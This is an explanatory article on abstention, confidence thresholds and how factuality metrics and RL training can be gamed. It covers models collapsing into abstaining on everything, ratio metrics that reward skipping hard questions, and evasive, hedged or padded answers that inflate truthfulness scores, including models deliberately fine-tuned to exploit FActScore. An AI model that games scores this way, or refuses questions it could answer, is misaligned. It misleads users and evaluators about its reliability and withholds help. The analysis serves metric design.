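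The experiments in *I-CALM* suggest that models react to the mention of a reward for abstaining more than to the payoffs as a whole. GPT-5 mini saw the payoffs, stated a confidence, and either answered or abstained. After each abstention, the researchers made it give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a correct answer or a wrong one. The thresholds in this table follow from the formula above:

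| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Optimal threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 10% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 6% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 9% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 78% | 32% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 moved the optimal threshold from 0.70 to 0.99 but barely changed the model's behaviour. Raising the reward for abstaining had a much larger effect, but even when an abstention was worth 40 correct answers, the model gave about two thirds of the correct answers it could have given.

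Prompts like this can help even if the model doesn't calculate expected payoffs. The full *I-CALM* prompt combines stated confidence, payoffs and a short list of principles such as truthfulness and humility. With it, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those answers wrong, compared with 53% wrong when it answered nearly everything. Stating confidence seems to prevent excessive caution, because without it the model answered only 25% of the questions. Simply telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had less predictable effects, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions when given that instruction.

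### Training with a reward for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the score changes the model's parameters, so it can shape behaviour without the model reading or understanding the rule. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model on logic puzzles, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These copies learned to abstain selectively, on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones.

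The pattern was similar but less sharp for a larger model on competition mathematics. The last two columns apply two different penalties to the reported shares of correct and wrong answers:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
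| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each penalized copy did best at the penalty it trained on, as expected with an incentive-compatible score. Training on a penalty of 10 would be a mistake for users who lose only one point per error, because the resulting copy withholds many correct answers.

Training with a penalty can also make a model abstain too much. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything, which earns 0. Answering selectively would have scored higher. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 earned 0.56 per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues scored it with a penalty of 20. *Honesty over Accuracy* also reports that this copy came close to total abstention on easy puzzles early in training, when its abstention rate rose to 97% before falling back to 10%.

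The same collapse can happen with a penalty of only 1. According to *KARL* (2026), models trained on rewards of 1, 0 and −1 often end up abstaining on all questions. The training method generates a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions are reinforced. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all of them have the same reward and the model learns nothing more.

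*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how a model can stop answering questions even when answering them would raise its average score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining earns 0, and a model has a 90% chance of being correct on 40% of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Answering earns 0.6 on average for the easier questions and −1.8 for the harder ones. Answering only the easier ones is best and earns 0.24 per question overall. But answering everything earns −0.84 per question, so if training adjusts a single tendency to answer that applies to all questions, it starts by lowering that tendency even for the easier ones.

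The learning signal is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers. The signal is about 25 times weaker at a = 0.01 than at a = 0.5, because the model rarely produces an answer that could earn a reward. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from −0.84 towards 0, so the training curve looks like steady progress. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which in this case answered nearly everything. Che and colleagues prove that this penalty's effect on training weakens by the same factor. Within ten training steps, language models in their experiments stopped answering questions they could still solve.

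In their analysis, this collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, which fits Mohamadi and colleagues' results fairly well. At the unpenalized model's final error rate, answering every logic puzzle would earn slightly more than zero on average with a penalty of 5 and clearly less than zero with penalties of 10 and 20. Abstention spiked at 10 and became total at 20. The match is only approximate, because the models were presumably less accurate early in training. Collapse also requires the model to use shared parameters across questions. If it could learn a separate tendency to answer each question, it would settle close to Chow's threshold.

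The training algorithm can change the intended threshold. GRPO, a widely used method, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. When a model has nearly stopped answering, a group of eight responses will usually contain at most one answer. After the division, that answer counts as +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. The model then learns from a rule with a threshold of 0.5, even if the developer chose the penalty to produce a threshold of 0.9.

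Some researchers have tried making the reward for abstaining depend on the question. In *TIAR* (2026), this reward falls from 1 when all the model's attempts fail to 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. This strengthens the incentive to abstain on hard questions and answer easy ones. But the threshold for answering stays at a 50% success rate, because an attempt is also worth 0 on average at that rate.

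Training a single model to follow whichever threshold the prompt states has proved harder than training for one fixed penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty in the prompt during training, the model's abstention moved in the right direction, but only weakly. Moon reports that Jiayun Wu and colleagues found decisions insensitive to the threshold, t, after similar training in 2025. Moon trained a model on examples of correct decisions instead of rewards, at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at t = 0.3, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made this model answer 93% of questions at t = 0.75, so its abstention depended heavily on the prompt's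 wording.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can always collect an answer and an estimate of the probability that it is correct, then show the answer only if the estimate exceeds t, so that the model doesn't decide whether to abstain. This can work better than telling the model to apply the threshold itself. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer had a negligible effect, but applying the optimal rule to their stated confidence improved their scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

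Moon tested this approach by asking each model, in a new chat, whether its answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert the model's probability of replying "true" into a calibrated estimate. A program then applied the threshold to these estimates and kept 46% of answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, this method scored higher than the models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line for all 12 checkpoints, with an average gain of 0.067 in the credit version of the score. At 0.75 there was no clear difference.

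A program like this always follows the threshold, but its results depend on how accurate its estimates are. When Moon calibrated the estimates on general trivia and applied them at t = 0.75 to a set that included many obscure facts, the program showed 29% of the answers and scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question.

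## How selective answering changes ratio metrics

Several widely used benchmarks report a ratio, such as the share of attempted questions that a model answered correctly. Abstaining changes the denominator, so it can improve a model's score without any gain in knowledge. The best abstention rate depends on the metric, and the same model scores best on one common metric by answering every question and on another by answering none.

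### Five metrics and five policies

Suppose a model answers c questions correctly and i incorrectly, and abstains on n, out of N in total. Five common metrics combine these counts as follows, where p is the probability that one more answer would be correct:

| Metric | Formula | One more answer helps if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | c/N | p > 0 |
| F1 | 2c/(2c + 2i + n) | p > F1/2 |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (c − i)/N | p > 0.5 |
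| Attempted accuracy | c/(c + i) | p > current attempted accuracy |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | i/(i + n) | never |

Take a model that faces 100 questions and knows its own chances. It has a 0.95 probability of being correct on 30 of them, 0.7 on 20, 0.4 on another 20 and 0.1 on the last 30. If it always answers the questions it is surest of first, it has five policies to choose from. These are the results for the expected numbers of correct and wrong answers:

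| Groups answered | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | F1 | Index | Attempted accuracy | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 53.5 | 46.5 | 53.5% | 0.535 | 7 | 53.5% | 100% |
| Top three | 50.5 | 19.5 | 50.5% | 0.594 | 31 | 72.1% | 39.4% |
| Top two | 42.5 | 7.5 | 42.5% | 0.567 | 35 | 85.0% | 13.0% |
| Top one | 28.5 | 1.5 | 28.5% | 0.438 | 27 | 95.0% | 2.1% |
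| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |

Each metric picks a different row as the best, although the model knows exactly the same things in all five.

Accuracy and the Index are cases of the threshold penalty, with penalties of 0 and 1. Attempted accuracy is an average over the answered questions, so answering another question raises its expected value only if the chance of getting that question right is above the current average. The best policy is therefore to answer any number of questions from the surest group and no others. Answering one question from that group gives the same expected 95% as answering all 30.

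The hallucination rate is the strangest of the five metrics because it rises when the model correctly answers a question it would otherwise have skipped, unless the model has made no mistakes. Its denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the extra correct answer shrinks the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. With the top two groups answered, the rate is 7.5/57.5, or 13.0%. One more correct answer raises it to 7.5/56.5, or 13.3%.

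A model can therefore learn a great deal and get a worse rate. Suppose it starts with 50 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions, for a rate of 10/50, or 20%. It then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to skip. It still makes 10 errors, but the denominator falls to 20, so the rate rises to 50%. The Index also rises, from 40 to 70. The rate falls when the model learns the answer to a question it used to get wrong.

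### The moving threshold of F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, proposed it as a single number for SimpleQA, while warning that it has a loophole. In the formula, every attempted question adds 2 to the denominator and every skipped one adds 1. Answering a skipped question therefore adds 1 to the denominator, whether the answer is right or wrong, and an average of 2p to the numerator. If D is the current denominator, answering helps when

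(2c + 2p)/(D + 1) > 2c/D,

which simplifies to p > c/D, and c/D is half of F1. In the example, F1 is 0.567 with two groups answered, so the threshold is 0.28 and the questions at 0.4 are worth answering. F1 then rises to 0.594, the threshold to 0.30, and the questions at 0.1 are still not worth it.

Wei and colleagues show that guessing always improves a model's expected F1 when the model is more than 50% sure, but this understates the problem. Guessing helps whenever the model's confidence exceeds half its F1. Because F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 50%, and for most models it is far lower.

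The threshold also depends on how good the model is. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 2,104 questions that they had to answer from memory. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.77 and Grok 4 Fast had 0.169. If each model had a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, abstaining would raise Gemini 3 Pro's F1, while guessing would raise Grok 4 Fast's. The metric gives the weakest models the most reason to guess, which users are unlikely to want. Adding easy questions to the benchmark would raise both models' thresholds, even though the hard questions stayed the same.

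Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini allows a small check of the formula. GPT-5-mini's F1 is 0.234, so its threshold is about 0.12. When told never to abstain, it got only about 9% of the extra answers right. That is below the threshold, so its F1 should have fallen, and it did, to about 0.22.

A model that gives many wrong answers can still have the same F1 as one that gives few. Wei and colleagues give the example of two models with an F1 of about 30%. One attempts every question and gets 30% right and 70% wrong. The other gets 19% of all questions right and about 5% wrong, so it is correct on 80% of those it attempts. Their Index scores would be −40 and +14.

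The choice of metric changed real rankings in the same paper:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | F1 | Attempted accuracy | Correct minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4% | 38.0% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 44.5% | −7.2 |

GPT-4o led on accuracy and F1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on the other two measures. Wei and colleagues credited Adam Kalai with pointing out the loophole, and recommended a fixed penalty for wrong answers as a way to get a single number without it. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, still uses F1 for SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. It describes abstention under F1 as "neither free nor fatal", but abstaining raises the expected score when a model's confidence is below the threshold.

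Cheng and colleagues rank models by accuracy and report F1 and attempted accuracy as secondary metrics. They point out that accuracy rewards guessing and attempted accuracy rewards abstaining. For example, GPT-5 mini had an abstention rate, which they call the "hedging rate", of 67.6%. It ranked 14th of 15 on accuracy (16.0%) but seventh on attempted accuracy (49.6%), just ahead of GPT-5.1, which answered 43.2% of all questions correctly. In a separate test with a search tool, Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first on attempted accuracy and sixth on accuracy.

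These rankings don't show that either model was gaming the metrics, and a cautious model may serve its users well. But attempted accuracy means little without coverage, since 49.6% on a third of the questions is a very different result from 48.7% on nearly nine tenths of them.

### The Omniscience Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released a benchmark in November 2025 that penalizes errors directly. Its 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models had no tools and were told in the prompt to give just the answer or make clear that they did not know it, because it was "better that you say this than get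 the wrong answer".

The prompt did not mention the 1-point penalty for wrong answers, so a model could not have worked out that the confidence threshold for answering was 0.5. A model that skipped a question when it was 60% confident was following its instructions reasonably, but it scored lower on average than if it had answered.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Partly correct means accurate but at the wrong level of detail. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" is partly correct. Such an answer scores 0 in the Index, the same as an abstention, and it counts in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator. A rounded answer can therefore never beat silence on either metric, and it does worse if the rounded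 figure turns out to be wrong, even though many users would be glad to have it. (Vague answers raise further problems for graders, which the next section covers.)

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model abstaining on every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth. They add that no model came close to this, since the two lowest attempt rates were 42% and 65%. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of the time, but nobody had yet had a chance to optimize for the new benchmark.

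The result reflects the questions as much as the Index. The agent had selected questions that frontier models found hard, and most models got more of them wrong than right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5. A model that answered everything with 50% accuracy would then score 25 instead of 0, and more models would outscore one that never answers. The lower penalty would also reduce the threshold for answering to one third. In the example with four groups, the best policy would then be to answer three groups instead of two.

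The Index and the hallucination rate use the same counts, so with accuracy as a percentage,

Index = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy).

Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort both had an accuracy of 39%, and their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. The formula gives an Index of about 0 for Grok 4 and about −10 for GPT-5. When accuracy is equal, a lower hallucination rate always gives a better Index. When accuracy differs, the two metrics can rank models differently. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but its accuracy was 16% and its Index was about −6.

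### Hallucination rates in autumn 2026

The name "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same total. The rate is actually a share of only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. For Gemini 3 Pro, those were 46% of the questions, and it gave a wrong answer to 88% of them, or about 40% of all questions. It led the Index at that point with a score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to its accuracy.

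The current version of the test has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores are not comparable with those from earlier versions. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard at the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released later in November.

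The formula above makes it possible to fill in most of what the rates leave out:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Index | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | about 68% (assumed) | about 49 | about 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | 48 | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 59% | 54 | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | at most about 49% | at most 46 | 2% to 4% |

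The accuracies of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon can be calculated from their rates and Index scores. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is consistent with the 66% the leaderboard lists for it at a slightly lower effort setting. Gemini 4 Argon was not in the top three on the Index, where the third-place score was 46, which limits how high its accuracy could have been. The row for GPT-6.2 Astra is a guess. Artificial Analysis ranked its accuracy second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and the best accuracy on the leaderboard two weeks earlier was 68%.

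GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% means that when it lacks the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon does so about one time in nine. Most of the answers Astra gives are still correct, about 78% if the guess is about right. The two rates aren't perfectly comparable, because each model's denominator contains a different set of questions. A model that answers more questions correctly leaves fewer in its denominator, and those may be questions on which it is harder for a model to detect that it lacks the right answer.

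The rates alone also aren't enough to choose a model. Gemini 4 Argon had both a lower rate and a lower Index than Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more correct answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 13 more wrong ones. It is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a correct one, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if the harm is greater than that.

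A very weak model can have an excellent hallucination rate. In September 2026, before the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question. GPT-6 Astra had the highest Index, at 44.

A drop in the rate is more encouraging when accuracy holds steady, because a model that abstained more often without regard to what it knew would also give fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

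The hallucination rate also affects the company's overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for 1 minus the hallucination rate. In the example with four groups, a model would get 5.4 of the 15 available points for answering everything, 8.6 for answering only the top two groups, and 5.0, a third of the total, for answering nothing.

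The combination's threshold also moves. It rises with both accuracy and the hallucination rate and, unlike F1's, can go well above one half. On a large test, one more answer helps only if p exceeds 1/(3 − 2 × accuracy − hallucination rate), with both expressed as fractions. For the model that answers the top two groups, the threshold is about 0.5. For a model with an accuracy of 68% and a hallucination rate of 59%, it is about 0.95, so withdrawing an answer it was 90% sure of would slightly raise its score. Such a model would gain much more by withdrawing its worst guesses first, which would also lower the threshold.

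### Choosing which questions a proper score covers

Strictly proper scoring rules can be gamed the same way if the evaluator averages scores over attempted questions only. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score on an event is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for a belief of 0.95 and 0.24 for a belief of 0.6. If a forecaster has 50 events of each kind, forecasting all of them gives an expected average of 0.144, and skipping the uncertain half improves it to 0.0475. Every forecast it makes is honest in both cases. Strict propriety makes honest reporting the best strategy once the forecaster has decided to forecast, but it doesn't cover the decision to forecast.

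Selective answering distorts comparisons between forecasters most. A second forecaster could know more about the uncertain half, enough to hold a belief of 0.9 or 0.1 about each of those events, and forecast all 100. Its average score would be 0.069, which is worse than the selective forecaster's, even though it knows more and gives more forecasts.

Evaluators can fix this by entering a default forecast d for every skipped event. Skipping then has the same expected Brier penalty as reporting d. For a forecaster with belief p, that penalty is (d − p)² higher than the penalty for reporting p, so skipping hurts unless p equals d. With a default of 0.5, the selective forecaster's average becomes 0.149, slightly worse than the 0.144 it would get by forecasting every event and much worse than the better-informed forecaster's 0.069. Forecasting an event at 0.6 instead of skipping it lowers the expected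 penalty by only 0.01, so a forecaster may still skip it if each forecast takes real work.

The default has to be a number that carries no information of its own. Using the average forecast of the other participants can bring back the incentive to skip. In the earlier series of events with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, a forecaster who knows only the overall rate expects a penalty of 0.25 for reporting 0.5. If the other participants know the true probabilities and the forecaster can't see their forecasts, skipping lowers the forecaster's expected penalty to 0.16, the same as theirs. The extra penalty of (d − p)² doesn't apply because that formula treats d as fixed, while the crowd's forecast varies with the outcome.

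Default probabilities work for events that the evaluator has chosen. When a model skips an open question, such as who won a prize, the evaluator has no answer whose chance of being correct could be set by default, and so still has to ask for a best guess.

### Risk-coverage curves

If the model gives an answer and a confidence for every question, the evaluator can decide later which answers to skip. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and, for each level of coverage, computes the risk, which is the share of wrong answers among those kept. For the model with four groups of questions, the risk is 5% at a coverage of 30%, 15% at 50%, 28% at 70% and 46.5% at 100%. A user who can tolerate an error rate of 15% can therefore let the model answer the half of the questions it is most confident about.

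The ratio metrics above each describe one point on such a curve. If partly correct answers are ignored, Gemini 4 Carbon has a risk of about 7% at 63% coverage, and Claude Opus 5.5 has a risk of about 21% at 83% coverage. One point on each curve is not enough to tell which model is better at recognizing its errors. Claude Opus 5.5 would match Gemini 4 Carbon's risk and coverage if it withheld its least confident answers until its coverage fell to 63%, and about two thirds of the withheld answers were wrong.

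Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The model in the example has an area of about 0.20 if it ranks its answers by their true probabilities, and 0.465 if it ranks them at random. Mistakes at the top of the ranking increase the area most. Among 100 answers, a wrong answer adds about 0.05 to the area if it is ranked first and 0.0001 if it is ranked last.

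The area under the curve depends on both a model's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks its answers. A model with 90% accuracy and completely random confidence has an area of 0.10, half that of the example model, which ranks its answers perfectly. If a model may refuse to answer and the curve covers only attempted questions, skipping hard questions again improves the score. Dropping the 30 hardest questions lowers the example model's area from 0.20 to 0.12.

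Training a model to minimize the area does not ensure honest confidence either. A reward by Luo and colleagues optimizes the area directly, but Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that it is not a proper score, so it does not necessarily give the model a reason to be calibrated.

The expected area is lowest when answers with a higher probability of being correct come first. Honest confidences put them in that order, but so does any other set of numbers with the same ranking. The example model could report 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 for its four groups instead of 0.95, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and its area would not change. A user who acted on every answer with a confidence above 0.9 would then act on all 100, and nearly half would be wrong.

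## Hedged and padded answers in truthfulness scores

When a model answers in sentences, it can change its score through wording alone, without knowing anything more. Suppose someone asks in what year the *Titanic* sank, and a model gives 1912 a probability of 0.6 and 1913 a probability of 0.3. Instead of answering "1912", it could make one of four moves:

| Move | Example | Scores it can raise | Why |
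| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noncommittal reply | "I have no comment." | Share of answers with no false statement | It asserts nothing |
| Vague or disjunctive claim | "It sank in 1912 or 1913." | Share of true answers, and grades from a program that searches for the right year | It is true if either year is right |
| Padding | "The Titanic was a ship. It sailed on water. It sank in 1912." | Share of claims that are true | It adds claims that can't fail |
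| Qualifying words | "It may have been around 1912, though accounts vary." | Ratings from people or models | It is unclear what would make it false |

If a score only counts true answers, a weaker claim never scores worse. For example, "1912" might have a 0.6 chance of being true, "1912 or 1913" a 0.9 chance, and "some time in the twentieth century" near certainty. An evaluator could divide the point among the alternatives, so that a correct pair of years earns half a point. "1912 or 1913" would then earn 0.45 on average, less than the 0.6 for "1912". Listing alternatives would never raise the expected score, because the average of several probabilities can't exceed the highest one. But a model that assigned the two years equal probability would also gain nothing by reporting that uncertainty to the user.

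### Evasion on TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested models on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model could be perfectly truthful by answering "No comment" to every question, so they also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question.

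| | True | True and informative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness (best model) | 58% | 21% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |

More than a third of GPT-3's answers were therefore true but uninformative. Different prompts changed its share of true answers considerably, but not its share of answers that were both true and informative. This suggests that the prompt encouraging truthfulness mostly replaced false answers with evasive ones. The paper's best-known finding is that larger models were less truthful, but they were also more informative. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered the mirror question with "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

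The second column creates the opposite incentive because, like accuracy, it rewards guessing. Adding the two columns with equal weight would give 2 points for a true and informative answer, 1 for an evasion and 0 for an informative falsehood. A model should then answer if its probability of being right is above 0.5, the same threshold as when wrong answers lose 1 point.

A yes-or-no label for informativeness does little to discourage vague claims. The answer "1912 or 1913" counts as informative because it reduces uncertainty, and it is more likely to be true than "1912".

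Caveats could inflate the scores given by the benchmark's automatic grader, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues trained on human judgments. The grader's ratings matched human judgments on 90% to 96% of answers from models left out of its training data. In 2022, however, preliminary checks by the TruthfulQA team suggested that it overrated InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. InstructGPT often added caveats, and in the grader's training data caveats tended to accompany true answers.

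A caveat can also be false. InstructGPT was asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Its answer was that this was difficult to say because it depended on factors such as population and research spending. Those factors may affect how many laureates a country has, but they don't make the laureates hard to count.

### Picking the true answer without the question

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which originally paired one true answer with several false ones. Many of the false answers were paraphrases of each other, so a model could often find the true one by picking the odd one out. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the discovery of this shortcut led to a revised version with only one false answer per question.

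The TruthfulQA team also defended the older results. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher with two options than with the original set. The team reasoned that if the extra options had been giving away the answer, capable models should have done better with more of them. This is weak evidence, because guesses are right much more often with only two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options. With five options, it would guess correctly on 20% of the questions it doesn't know. Even if a trick doubled that to 40%, the model would score only 76%.

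The revised version has shortcuts too. Chandak and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to pick the true answer from the two options without seeing the question. It was right on 83% of the questions it had not trained on, compared with 50% by chance. The options may contain clues. For example, a prediction of seven years of bad luck sounds like a superstition whatever the question is.

This result does not show that ordinary models use such clues when they are given the question. But a developer who trained a model on similar data could raise its truthfulness score without making it more truthful.

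Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the multiple-choice options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference answer. On mathematics problems, a matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters had an agreement of 0.97 with a rule-based checker, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.26 for multiple choice. Removing the options prevents models from exploiting them, but the matching model must still determine whether "1912 or 1913" matches "1912".

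### Padding and factual precision

For longer texts such as biographies, evaluators often use factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a source supports. A language model splits the answer into short claims, and software checks each one against Wikipedia or search results. If c of n claims are true, adding k trivial truths changes the score from c/n to (c + k)/(n + k). For example, an answer with 6 true claims out of 10 scores 60%. Adding 20 trivial truths raises the score to 87% (26 of 30), although the four false claims remain.

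Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that repetition can also raise a score. For example, a biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times could get a perfect score. To see whether models could learn these tricks, they wrote a few sample biographies full of obvious or repeated facts, used them to generate more examples, and fine-tuned two models on those examples.

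Their remedy, CORE, selects which claims to check:

1. List statements that are true of almost anyone in the domain, such as "this person breathes".
2. Weight each claim in the answer by how surprising it would be to someone who already knew those statements. Claims that follow from them get no credit.
3. Choose the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another.
4. Check only the chosen claims.

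These are the results for biographies with FActScore, a widely used measure of factual precision:

| Answers | Without CORE | With CORE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to give obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to give obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

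Without CORE, the much weaker GPT-2 easily outscored Mistral's normal answers by stating obvious facts. In another test, Jiang and colleagues inserted errors into good biographies and then padded them. The padded biographies could score higher than the error-free originals under ordinary scoring, but never did with CORE.

CORE also counters answers that list alternatives. An answer that includes both "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" normally scores 50%. If the list of claims also contains "the coin lands heads and tails", CORE selects that claim because it is more surprising than the other two put together. That claim is false, so the answer scores 0.

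As with attempted accuracy, a model can still score well by making only a few informative claims that it is sure of. Evaluators often penalize short answers to discourage this, but without something like CORE, a model can avoid the penalty by padding its answer.

CORE may also lower the scores of ordinary answers. The score for Mistral's normal answers to medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues trained their models to exploit the ordinary metric, so their results don't show what a model would do if trained against CORE itself. They warn that CORE can't stop every manipulation and that it depends on other models to judge whether one claim implies another.

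### Empty phrases

Some automatic metrics give summaries higher scores for including phrases with no factual content. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied six metrics that rate whether a summary is consistent with its source document. They found that word pairs such as "the document" and "document discusses" were unusually common in highly rated summaries. They then added "the document discusses" to the end of other summaries and, in a separate test, added a sentence saying that the summary agreed with the document.

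These additions raised scores on four of the six metrics by about 0.1 to 0.15 on average, comparable to the gain when people corrected actual errors. In one hand-picked example, adding the fragment after the claim that water has "structural memory" raised the score from 0.005 to 0.49. The phrases alone, without any summary, scored on average more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries.

The scores from a prompted GPT-4o-mini barely changed, and Ramprasad and Wallace consider this kind of grader the most robust of the six. But it relied partly on its own knowledge instead of the source document. When the document contained false information, it rated an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases. When the document was accurate, it rated the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.

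### Human ratings and resistance to manipulation

Researchers usually validate a text metric by checking that it correlates with human ratings. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, argue that a metric also has to withstand attempts to raise the score. They compared metrics on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions in three ways:

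- They measured the correlation with human ratings.
- They removed or corrupted information and checked whether the score fell.
- They changed the wording without adding information and checked that the score did not rise.

One of the rewording tests, "Opinion Shift (Neutral)", turns firm claims into noncommittal ones, so "the method is effective" becomes "the method may have some merit". Other tests exaggerate every claim, add meaningless filler or simply rephrase the text.

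They tested four language models as judges, each of which rated a text by comparing it with a reference. They also tested three metrics based on mutual information, a measure of how much two texts reveal about each other. The correlations are the lowest and highest across four datasets:

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Failures when information was removed or corrupted (of 37) | Failures when wording changed (of 30) |
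| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
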